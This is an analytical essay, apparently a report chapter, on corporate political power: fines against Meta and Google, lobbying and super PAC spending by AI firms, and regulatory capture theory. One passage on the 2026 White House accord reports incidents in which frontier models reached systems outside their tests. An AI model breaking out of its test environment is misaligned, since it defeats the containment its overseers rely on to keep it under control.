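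It is hard to tell how much political influence Big Tech's money buys. In July 2024 the US Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made platforms take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The House of Representatives did not vote on it before that Congress ended. NetChoice, a trade group that counts Meta and Google among its members, opposed the bill, but so did the American Civil Liberties Union, which feared censorship.

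### Penalties measured against market value

On July 12, 2019, newspapers reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would fine Facebook $5 billion for breaking its privacy promises, by far the largest privacy penalty ever. Facebook's shares rose 1.8 percent that day, adding about $10 billion to the company's value, twice the fine. Investors have mostly reacted the same way to later penalties.

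| Penalty | Amount | Market value | Penalty as share of value | Share price that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC privacy fine, Facebook, July 2019 | $5 billion | $585 billion | 0.9% | up 1.8% |
| EU digital markets fine, Apple, April 2025 | €500 million | $3.1 trillion | 0.02% | up 2.4% |
| EU digital markets fine, Meta, April 2025 | €200 million | $1.3 trillion | 0.02% | up 4% |
| EU advertising fine, Google, September 2025 | €2.95 billion | $2.8 trillion | 0.1% | up 1.2% |
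| Teen safety settlement, Meta, August 2026 | $12.7 billion guaranteed | $1.8 trillion (October) | 0.7% | up about 1% |
| New Mexico privacy penalty, Meta, October 2026 | $25 billion | $1.8 trillion | 1.4% | up 0.5% |

A penalty can hurt a company even if its share price rises. Prices respond to how news compares with what investors expected, so a $5 billion fine would be good news if they had expected $7 billion. Market-wide moves also affect share prices, and the whole market rose on the day Apple and Meta were fined in 2025.

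In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law more than 43 million times by misleading Facebook users about their data. The case followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data harvested from roughly 87 million profiles. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the penalty, at up to $5,000 per violation, came to $219 billion, or about 12 percent of Meta's value, before the judge reduced it to $25 billion. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if its stock price suffered, according to *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026). Meta had wanted to pay no more than $3.4 billion.

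Meta's shares closed up 0.47 percent that day and gained about 6.7 percent more after hours, when the company published its quarterly results (정 (2026), in *메타 3분기 매출 26% 늘었지만⋯소송 비용에 순익 부진*). Investors probably expected an appeal to cut the penalty and cared more about a 26 percent rise in revenue.

Delay is expensive for Meta because interest accrues at 15 percent a year, or about $3.75 billion, as Rijo (2026) calculated in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*. But delay had already helped the company. The data harvesting came to light in 2015, when a firm whose investors want 10 percent a year would have valued a $25 billion bill due in 2026 at under $9 billion. A company deciding whether to take a risk would discount the bill further for the chance that nobody would ever sue.

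Penalties for harm to young users began small relative to Big Tech's market value. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case over children's safety, about 0.02 percent of the company's value in October. The same week, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a suit brought by a young user. In August the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay about $567 million more to repair the damage and to change how its apps work in the state, but that judgment is on hold while Meta contests it.

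The largest case went to trial in Oakland, California, that same month. Meta had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts thought unlikely or impossible (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Within ten days Meta settled with 52 attorneys general. Published totals range from $17 billion to $18.59 billion, partly because some include a separate privacy deal and some include payments to Texas, which made its own agreement.

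Only about $12.7 billion is guaranteed, and Meta has ten years to pay it. Ten yearly payments of $1.27 billion, each a little over two days of Meta's revenue, are worth about $9.8 billion today at a 5 percent discount rate. That is close to the $9.89 billion Meta deducted from its third-quarter profit. According to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), the charge cut operating income from about $22.9 billion to $13 billion. In the same quarter, Meta spent $34.9 billion on capital projects, largely AI infrastructure.

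Investors respond much more strongly to threats to growth than to fines. On July 26, 2018, Facebook lost about $119 billion, or 19 percent, of its market value, the day after it warned that revenue growth would slow and spending on safety and security would rise. The loss was 24 times the later FTC fine. Safety spending was only one of several causes, and slower growth was probably the main one, but the episode taught managers that investors would punish a disappointing forecast far more than a fine.

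### What Meta's documents show

A penalty affects safety only if it changes a company's decisions. Leaks and court cases have made many of Meta's decisions public. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of internal Facebook documents to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the US securities regulator, and more came out in later lawsuits.

One set of leaked documents concerns Facebook's news feed. In 2018 the company began to favour posts that attracted comments and shares, using a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Employees later found that the change also spread angry and false posts, and they proposed fixes. In April 2020 an employee who had briefed chief executive Mark Zuckerberg on one of these fixes wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Responding to the leaks in October 2021, Zuckerberg said the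 company did not put profit ahead of safety. He said that advertisers do not want to appear next to angry content, and that the 2018 change had reduced viral video even though Facebook knew people would spend less time on the site.

Two other cases concern teenagers on Instagram, and in both the company eventually made the change it had resisted:

- From 2019 Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on posts, under the name Project Daisy. The company's own tests found little effect on users' wellbeing, and the states that later sued alleged that lost advertising revenue helped persuade it not to make hidden likes the default. In 2021 it offered them as an option.
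- In 2020 Zuckerberg rejected a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, against the advice of some of his staff. He later said that there was too little evidence of harm to justify limiting what people could express.

Meta now blocks teenagers from using those filters, and under the 2026 settlement it must hide like counts from them by default. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes such changes as building on long-standing efforts, including the automatic protections for teenagers that the company introduced in 2024.

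The company's response to a 2021 request for staff is harder to explain by its size. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, asked Zuckerberg for a few dozen more people to work on users' wellbeing. According to the states' complaint, he waited months and then heard that staffing was too tight. If each engineer cost $500,000 a year, 50 of them would have cost $25 million, or less than 0.1 percent of that year's $39 billion profit. A very valuable firm should easily afford precautions with a fixed price, but this one apparently chose not to buy them. One possible reason is that the team's recommendations would have reduced engagement, which would have cost the company far more than the team's salaries.

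According to Ortutay's report, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified at the Oakland trial that Meta consistently put profits above safety and that it earns nothing from people once they put its apps down. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, defended the company's record in the same courtroom. Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement.

The plaintiffs chose which documents to present, so the documents are weak evidence of how often Meta accepted a loss of engagement for safety. But they are more reliable than the company's later explanations, because they date from when the decisions were still open.

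### A settlement that depends on competitors

The settlement also shows how competition limits what a rich company will accept. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which they can lift only with a parent's permission, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Meta will pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and each pays a matching sum. If they do, Meta's own limits become stricter. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) includes Snap, the owner of Snapchat, among the competitors that must be bound by similar rules.

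Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app simply move to another. If so, a limit that binds only Meta drives away its users and protects fewer children. Similarly, in Li Gan's model, a lab that delays alone bears a larger cost and removes less of the danger. The condition also gives the states a $5.3 billion incentive to pursue Meta's competitors. A sceptic could answer that the condition gives Meta an excuse to keep the weaker limits for years.

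An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can report problems directly to a committee of attorneys general. Meta must correct any serious weakness, but the auditor's recommendations are not otherwise binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audits confidential. If so, parents will have less information about Instagram than Iowa kerosene buyers had about a barrel with an inspector's stencil, though the auditor should be harder to fool than the inspector was.

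### The Google and Meta antitrust cases

The government has challenged the market power of both companies, and it has done better against Google.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, in part by paying $26.3 billion in 2021 alone to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but in September 2025 he refused. Google may still pay to be the default, but it may not demand exclusivity, and it must share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Mehta cited the rise of AI chatbots as a reason for caution, since investors were already funding new competitors to Google. Alphabet's shares rose 9 percent the next day, adding about $230 billion to its market value. That is more than 60 times the European fine that followed two days later, which suggests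 that investors fear changes to the business much more than fines. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

Google lost a second case in April 2025, when Judge Leonie Brinkema found that it had illegally monopolized two markets for the software that places advertisements on websites. The Justice Department asked her to order the sale of Google's advertising exchange. At closing arguments that November, she worried that a sale would take too long because Google would appeal first.

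Meta won the case that the FTC brought in 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram, for $1 billion in 2012, and WhatsApp, for $19 billion in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube now compete for the same users' time. The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would appeal. Meta now also cites competition from TikTok and YouTube as the reason it cannot protect teenagers alone.

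### Studies of market power and politics

A few companies are too small a sample to show whether size leads to political power, since each has its own history. Economists have studied the question using theory and larger samples.

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), Luigi Zingales of the University of Chicago argued that economists had neglected firms' ability to change the rules they operate under. He described a "Medici vicious circle", after the Florentine banking family, in which a firm uses money to gain political power and then uses that power to make more money. How far this goes depends on conditions outside the market, such as campaign finance law, the independence of prosecutors and the strength of the press. The article supports its argument with historical examples but does not estimate an effect.

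Market concentration encourages lobbying because a large firm keeps more of the gains. Suppose a rule change is worth $100 million to an industry and takes $30 million of lobbying to win. If the industry had ten equal firms, each would gain $10 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone. A firm with half the market would gain $50 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign itself.

Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti tested this idea in *Political Power and Market Power* (2021), using data on US mergers, lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. They found that merged firms spent substantially more on lobbying than the separate firms had spent together beforehand, and that the increase lasted. Lobbying by their industries' trade associations also rose substantially and stayed higher. The evidence that mergers increased campaign contributions was weaker.

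A firm that expects a political fight might merge and lobby for the same reason. To account for this, the researchers also predicted mergers from wider trends that no single firm controls, and again found more lobbying. But the study measures spending, which does not prove that the merged firms got the policies they wanted.

In *Connecting to Power* (2023), Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti studied what firms gain from political connections by matching records of Italian firms, workers and local politicians from 1993 to 2014. They counted a firm as connected if it employed a local politician. Market leaders were much more likely than their competitors to be connected, and less likely to innovate. Connected firms survived longer and grew faster in revenue and employment, but their productivity did not improve.

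Large employers are more likely to have a councillor on the payroll by chance, and successful firms may attract politicians. The study therefore also looked at close local elections, where a few votes decided whether a firm's politician was on the winning side. Firms on the winning side grew faster, but again without becoming more productive, which suggests the connection itself helped them grow. The favours mostly involved local permits and paperwork, so the size of the effect may not carry over to national regulation of a trillion-dollar company.

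Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) helps explain why companies can spend so little on lobbying and still find it worthwhile. Kang found that lobbying changed the chance that Congress would enact an energy policy only very slightly, but the policies were worth so much to the firms that the average return was over 130 percent. The return would be higher for firms with more at stake, including those whose higher market value reflects profits that a law could take away.

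## What have AI firms spent on politics, and what did they get?

The AI labs entered politics later than Big Tech, but their spending has grown quickly. Anthropic's federal lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios. In 2026 the industry also financed two opposing election networks, and leaders of six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump. Critics call the result regulatory capture, though whether it qualifies depends on how the term is defined.

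### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler set out the theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that an industry normally acquires its regulation and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Besides money, a firm can want benefits from the state such as a barrier against new competitors or limits on a substitute product. Politicians can supply these because they need votes and campaign funds, and because the people who pay for the favour barely notice the cost. In one of Stigler's examples, from the 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

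Stigler's theory doesn't easily explain cases in which the industry lost. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, although most of the companies wanted to keep the rules that protected them. The theory also makes it too easy to accuse an industry of capturing its regulator, because a rule that an industry likes may be good for everyone else too.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone alleging capture must first describe what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute. They must then show that a rule, or its enforcement, moved away from the public interest and toward what the industry wanted. Finally, they must show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Even then the capture may be weak, meaning that the public is still better off with the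 distorted rule than with none.

Regulatory capture can also lead to either more regulation or less. In Stigler's version, firms obtain regulation that keeps competitors out. Carpenter described a "corrosive" version, in which firms weaken the rules that restrain them. Critics accuse AI companies of both.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that none of this requires bribery. It adds that groups other than regulated firms might also try to steer an AI regulator. Lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies could all want rules that protect their work from automation.

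### Why firms spend so little on politics

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies spend so little on politics when policy is worth so much to them. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder revived the question in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Defense contractors and people associated with them gave about $13 million to candidates and parties for the 2000 elections, and the government spent about $134 billion on defense contracts that year. If donations bought contracts, the contractors would probably have given far more.

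They concluded that donations buy very little. Most campaign money came from individuals, who gave more as they grew richer, much as they would to a cause they enjoyed supporting. In about three quarters of the published tests they reviewed, donations had no significant effect on how legislators voted, or had the opposite of the expected effect.

Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan gave a less comforting explanation in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013). In their model, an interest group threatens to fund a politician's opponent unless the politician does what it wants. If the politician gives in, the group never has to spend the money, so spending records would understate its influence.

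The two explanations have different implications for the AI industry. If money buys little influence, a large loss at the polls changes little. If the industry's influence comes from threats, a public failure weakens that influence because politicians stop being afraid.

### Lobbying by the labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. That was 22 percent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026.

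POGO did not split the total by company. The latest figures that do are for the second quarter, from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). They add up to $4.4 million for the three companies, whereas POGO's percentages imply about $6.1 million, possibly because POGO also counted what outside lobbying firms reported receiving, which the companies' own reports should already include. The table uses the lower figures and assumes that each company keeps spending at its second-quarter rate for a year.

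| Company | Lobbying, second quarter of 2026 | Market value in late 2026 | Yearly lobbying per $1 million of market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | $1.8 trillion | $13.30 |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $1.75 trillion | $4.50 |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.25 trillion | $3.80 |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | $3.8 trillion | $2.80 |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $3.6 trillion | $1.40 |

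POGO's higher total gives a similar ratio for the three AI companies together. They spend $30 million a year and have a combined value of $6.6 trillion, which works out to about $4.50 per million dollars of value, or 0.00045 percent.

Even that small budget can be a good investment. In the worked example, a firm worth $1.5 trillion lost $30 billion by delaying a model. If Congress were considering a law that would force such a delay, a year of Anthropic's lobbying, at about $7.9 million, would pay for itself if it cut the chance of the law passing by one in 3,800. A firm worth $20 billion would lose only $400 million from the delay, so the same lobbying would have to cut the chance by one in 50. Market value matters here, though it cancelled out of the firm's own decision about whether to wait, because a delay costs more as the firm grows but lobbying does not.

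The example exaggerates the incentive, because a law would delay rivals too. In Li Gan's model of three labs, a month's delay costs each lab 0.25 percent of its value if all three stop. For a firm worth $1.5 trillion, that is $3.75 billion, so the lobbying would still pay for itself if it cut the chance of the law by about one in 475.

The companies reported lobbying on many subjects besides safety. According to Stan, the two labs' subjects included copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and defence procurement. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that all the major labs were following the government's work on safety standards. A filing lists the subjects of lobbying but not what the company asked for, so nobody can tell from the totals how much went toward weaker rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action,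 overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", since Anthropic spends heavily on the other side.

Many organizations besides the labs also lobby on AI. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counted more than 3,500 lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025. About 30 percent of them worked for software and services companies. The rest worked for industries such as health care, finance, media and manufacturing, some of which want protection from AI companies.

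### What Nvidia got

Nvidia is the clearest example of a company that raised its lobbying and then got what it wanted. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia's federal lobbying rose sevenfold in 2025 to $4.9 million, and that the White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. In May 2025, Nvidia had told investors that the ban on one chip would cost it about $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. That is more than 1,600 times what it spent on lobbying that year.

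It is hard to say how much the lobbying contributed to the change. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the case to Trump in person, and a meeting costs almost nothing. The administration had its own arguments for the sales, including the hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Opponents in both parties thought the sales would help a military rival. The case meets most of Carpenter and Moss's test, since the company clearly wanted the change and worked for it, but people still dispute whether the change served the public interest and whether the lobbying caused it.

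### Two networks in the 2026 midterms

Companies may not give money directly to federal candidates, a ban that dates to the scandal over corporate campaign gifts in Standard Oil's era. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, however, they have been free to buy their own election advertising. Most do so through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

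Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. That is about one day of Anthropic's revenue. The center, which favours stricter campaign finance law, argues that the donors copied the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC Fairshake spent heavily in 2024 to reward allies and punish critics.

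The AI donors were divided, unlike the crypto donors. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the larger network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. The network wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws.

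The other network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards, and much of its money came from Anthropic. Dario Amodei personally gave its super PAC $1 million (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic gave $40 million in two payments to Public First Action (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, New York Post). Public First Action is a nonprofit linked to the super PACs, and Anthropic specified that nobody could use its money on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. But a group that receives $40 million for other work can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

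The networks spent the most on the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that from January 2027 will require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge put the total for both networks at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

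Leading the Future could count this as a victory, since other legislators now knew how much writing an AI safety law might hurt them politically. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network spent $8 million to replace one supporter of regulation with another. Public First lost despite spending nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

The networks became much more cautious afterwards. They had put $50.7 million into primaries, mostly in competitive races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and ended with just over $20 million unspent.

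Its largest spending in a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million to support the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races also lost. Because Public First's Republicans lost too, the results probably had more to do with a bad election for the party than with voters' opinions about AI rules. Voters expressed their views on data centers more directly, opposing them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

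The table shows the two contests for which the competing sums are clearest.

| Race | Spender and position | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York House primary | Leading the Future, against Bores | $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| New York House primary | Public First, for Bores | about $15 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates, for Graham | $4.8 million | Graham lost |

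About $20 million of the roughly $28 million in the table backed the losing side. In October, before the general election, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC can report a high success rate even if it loses most of the close races it spends heavily on. Suppose it gives $100,000 to each of 60 candidates who are certain to win, and spends $5 million in each of four close races, of which it wins one. It has backed 61 winners out of 64, a success rate of 95 percent, but has spent $15 million of its $26 million on candidates who lost.

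White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examined Fairshake's claim to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in the 2026 midterms. By White's count, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. The industry's largest loss was in Ohio, where crypto groups spent $64 million to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. Fairshake had taken credit for Brown's defeat in 2024, but he won this time.

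Ten wins out of 18 is about what tossing a coin would produce. This doesn't prove that the money had no effect, since a group may spend most on candidates who are in trouble and would have lost more often without it. For the same reason, losing a few close races does not show that AI money drove voters away. Chance could also explain such losses, since a network backing candidates in four even contests would lose at least three of them about 31 percent of the time.

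White found the same pattern among the AI groups. Their candidates won the races that were never in doubt, but most of the money they spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost. The AI and crypto groups together spent about $250 million. The AI networks spent $79 million of that across 68 House and Senate seats, and more than a quarter of the AI networks' money went to the Bores primary.

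Donors can still benefit from giving to candidates in safe seats, who remember who helped them and may return a phone call. But small gifts to sure winners don't frighten anyone. If Chamon and Kaplan are right that influence comes mostly from the threat of spending, the industry's 2026 losses did more than waste money, because they made that threat less credible. White makes this point about crypto, whose influence rested on lawmakers' fear of Fairshake. It also applies to Leading the Future, which has a much shorter record of winning.

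### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The industry was much more successful in the White House. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for artificial intelligence) with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

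According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent models from breaking into other systems.
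2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The text leaves open turning the measures into law later, but it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives customers with a public promise, as it did with Facebook over privacy, but promises this general would be hard to enforce that way.

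The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside their tests. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as Washington's response to those failures. The signers disagreed about how much it settled. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

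None of the four layers requires a lab to postpone a training run or withhold a finished model. They cost salaries and fees, which a trillion-dollar company can afford and often has reason to pay anyway. A lab could follow the accord fully and still release a model on its commercial schedule. The outside audit could be useful if auditors publish their findings, because customers and legislators could then compare companies. If the findings stay with the board, outsiders will have to rely mostly on what the companies say.

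### Washington and the state laws

Congress has not passed a general safety law for frontier AI, so the main U.S. laws of that kind come from states, especially California and New York. Companies that dislike those laws can seek a federal law that overrides them, which is called preemption.

The industry has a reasonable argument for replacing state AI laws with a national one. Fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow, and a model released in one state is available in all of them. A national law as strict as New York's would cut the paperwork without reducing anyone's protection. But the first serious attempt to override state laws, a provision in the Republicans' 2025 budget bill, would have suspended their enforcement for ten years without setting national rules in their place. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

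Trump tried another route on December 11, 2025, with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* reports that major AI companies shared the administration's preference for one federal standard, and that Congress would have to act for such a policy to last. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and no federal AI safety statute exists.

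The White House (2026) has since proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which had not been enacted by July 2026. A single national rulebook was still one of Leading the Future's aims in November, so its donors had apparently not yet got what they paid for. Many of the bills Congress has considered run counter to the group's aims. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of them intended to reduce harm from the technology.

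### How strong is the evidence of capture?

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues for a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, makes the most detailed academic case that AI companies are capturing regulation. It lists 27 mechanisms by which companies can do this, based on research about the tobacco, oil and pharmaceutical industries and on ten months of weekly discussions of AI news. They include lobbying, political donations, officials moving between government and industry, breaking existing laws, exaggerating what a technology can do, and complaining publicly that rules are unfair.

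Two members of the team then read 100 news articles and marked every mechanism they found. Twenty-five articles came from a collection the researchers shared among themselves. The other 75 were Reuters reports, sampled from coverage around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. The team found 249 instances. Eleven articles, all from Reuters, contained none. Apart from tactics for shaping public debate, the largest group among the ten most frequent mechanisms was evasion of the law, which included disregard for existing laws (17 percent) and self-serving interpretation of them (14 percent). In 49 articles, someone also offered a justification, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

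The paper is a useful catalogue of tactics but weak evidence that any particular rule is captured. Before the two readers settled their differences by discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. The results also depend heavily on the sample. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers had collected and in 3 percent of the Reuters ones. The researchers marked some kind of capture in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles, so their method can't do much to separate captured policies from others. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the tactics changed any regulation.

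Some of the events they cite come closer to passing Carpenter and Moss's test. Independent experts drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with industry taking part, and successive drafts weakened it until protections for human rights became optional. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, obtained documents that it says show companies won weaker safety duties and exemptions for their products. The code changed in the direction that lobbyists wanted, and the documents give some evidence of how. It is unclear whether the drafters gave way to pressure or came to believe that the earlier versions would not work.

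The American record is more mixed, and several events are hard to reconcile with a captured government. The administration placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026 and lifted them after the company added safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia's article. The government also delayed the release of OpenAI's latest model that spring, according to Axios. The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed the AI companies, and Anthropic has been fighting the Pentagon in court over the military use of its models.

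These actions don't fully answer the critics. An official who can delay one company's product may also favour another's, so firms have a strong reason to stay friendly with the White House. General rules would protect the public more reliably because they would bind every lab, whether or not the White House favoured it.

| Policy | Who in the industry wanted it | What happened | Fit with the strict test |
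|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year block on state AI laws, 2025 | Investors and several large companies, though Amodei opposed it publicly | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Industry pressure failed |
| Executive order against state laws, 2025 | Supporters of one federal standard | Signed, but state laws stand until a court or Congress acts | Partial, since the administration may have wanted it anyway |
| Sale of advanced chips to China | Nvidia | White House reversed its ban | Clear gain for one firm, uncertain cause |
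| White House accord, 2026 | All six signers | Signed, with no legal force | Possible, if it took the place of a law that would otherwise have passed |
| New York's RAISE Act | Leading the Future's donors opposed this kind of law | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Industry pressure failed |

AI companies have tried hard to weaken American regulation, but this record does not support the claim that they have captured it. They got most from the president and least from voters and Congress. The accord is the hardest case to judge. A voluntary promise can remove the pressure for a law, as AT&T's Kingsbury Commitment did in 1913, but Congress was not close to passing a frontier safety law in September 2026, and its deadlock alone would be enough to explain the absence of one.

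*Corporations and Regulators* (2013) may help explain why results varied so much. In its model, capture becomes likely when a company stands to gain a lot relative to what the official granting the benefit stands to lose. AI companies' potential gains have grown with their market value, but so have politicians' potential losses, because voters have become angry about data centers and jobs. A senator who voted to block state AI laws would have had to defend the vote at home. A private promise or an export licence carries much less political risk, because few voters follow such things.

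### Do safety rules protect the largest labs?

The opposite accusation is that the large labs want regulation because small competitors can't afford to comply with it. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told the New York Post, speaking about Anthropic, that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, went further and argued that big business didn't need to capture these rules because it had created them.

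The accusation makes economic sense. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year for testing, lawyers and reports. That would be 0.015 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace, but 20 percent for a start-up with revenue of $50 million, which might give up. Anthropic could therefore support the law purely out of self-interest.

But the state laws that Anthropic's allies defend put most of the burden on the large firms they supposedly protect. California's law reserves its heaviest duties for developers of very large models with more than $500 million of yearly revenue, and New York adopted a similar limit. The start-up in the example would pay nothing. A company just above the limit would pay 2 percent of its revenue, which would put it at a disadvantage to Anthropic but wouldn't shut it out of the market.

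The industry's behaviour also fits the accusation badly. OpenAI is an incumbent, so it should gain from rules that keep newcomers out, yet its president helped pay for the campaign against them. Andreessen and Horowitz's opposition fits better, since they invest in start-ups that such rules could harm. But if safety laws mainly protected the leading labs, those labs would probably not be on opposite sides.

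A lab can also have a selfish reason to want regulation that does not harm the public. A lab loses much less by pausing if its rivals must pause too, so a company worried about its own models would gain by asking the government to restrict every lab. Its support for the law would be self-interested, but the law could still make people safer. For this reason, Carpenter and Moss's test depends on whether a rule moves away from the public interest, and not only on who profits from it.

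Future rules could deserve more suspicion than the current ones. A licence that only a few companies could obtain would directly shut out competitors. A ban on publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would do the same, since free models compete with the ones Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Such rules might still be justified if the danger were great enough, but the Carterfone case is a reason to look first for a standard that any developer could meet.

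## Would a government restrain firms on which its economy depends?

Structural power is the influence a firm has because the economy or the state depends on it. Officials may drop a rule they expect to reduce jobs, investment or savings, even if no firm lobbies against it.

### Lindblom's argument

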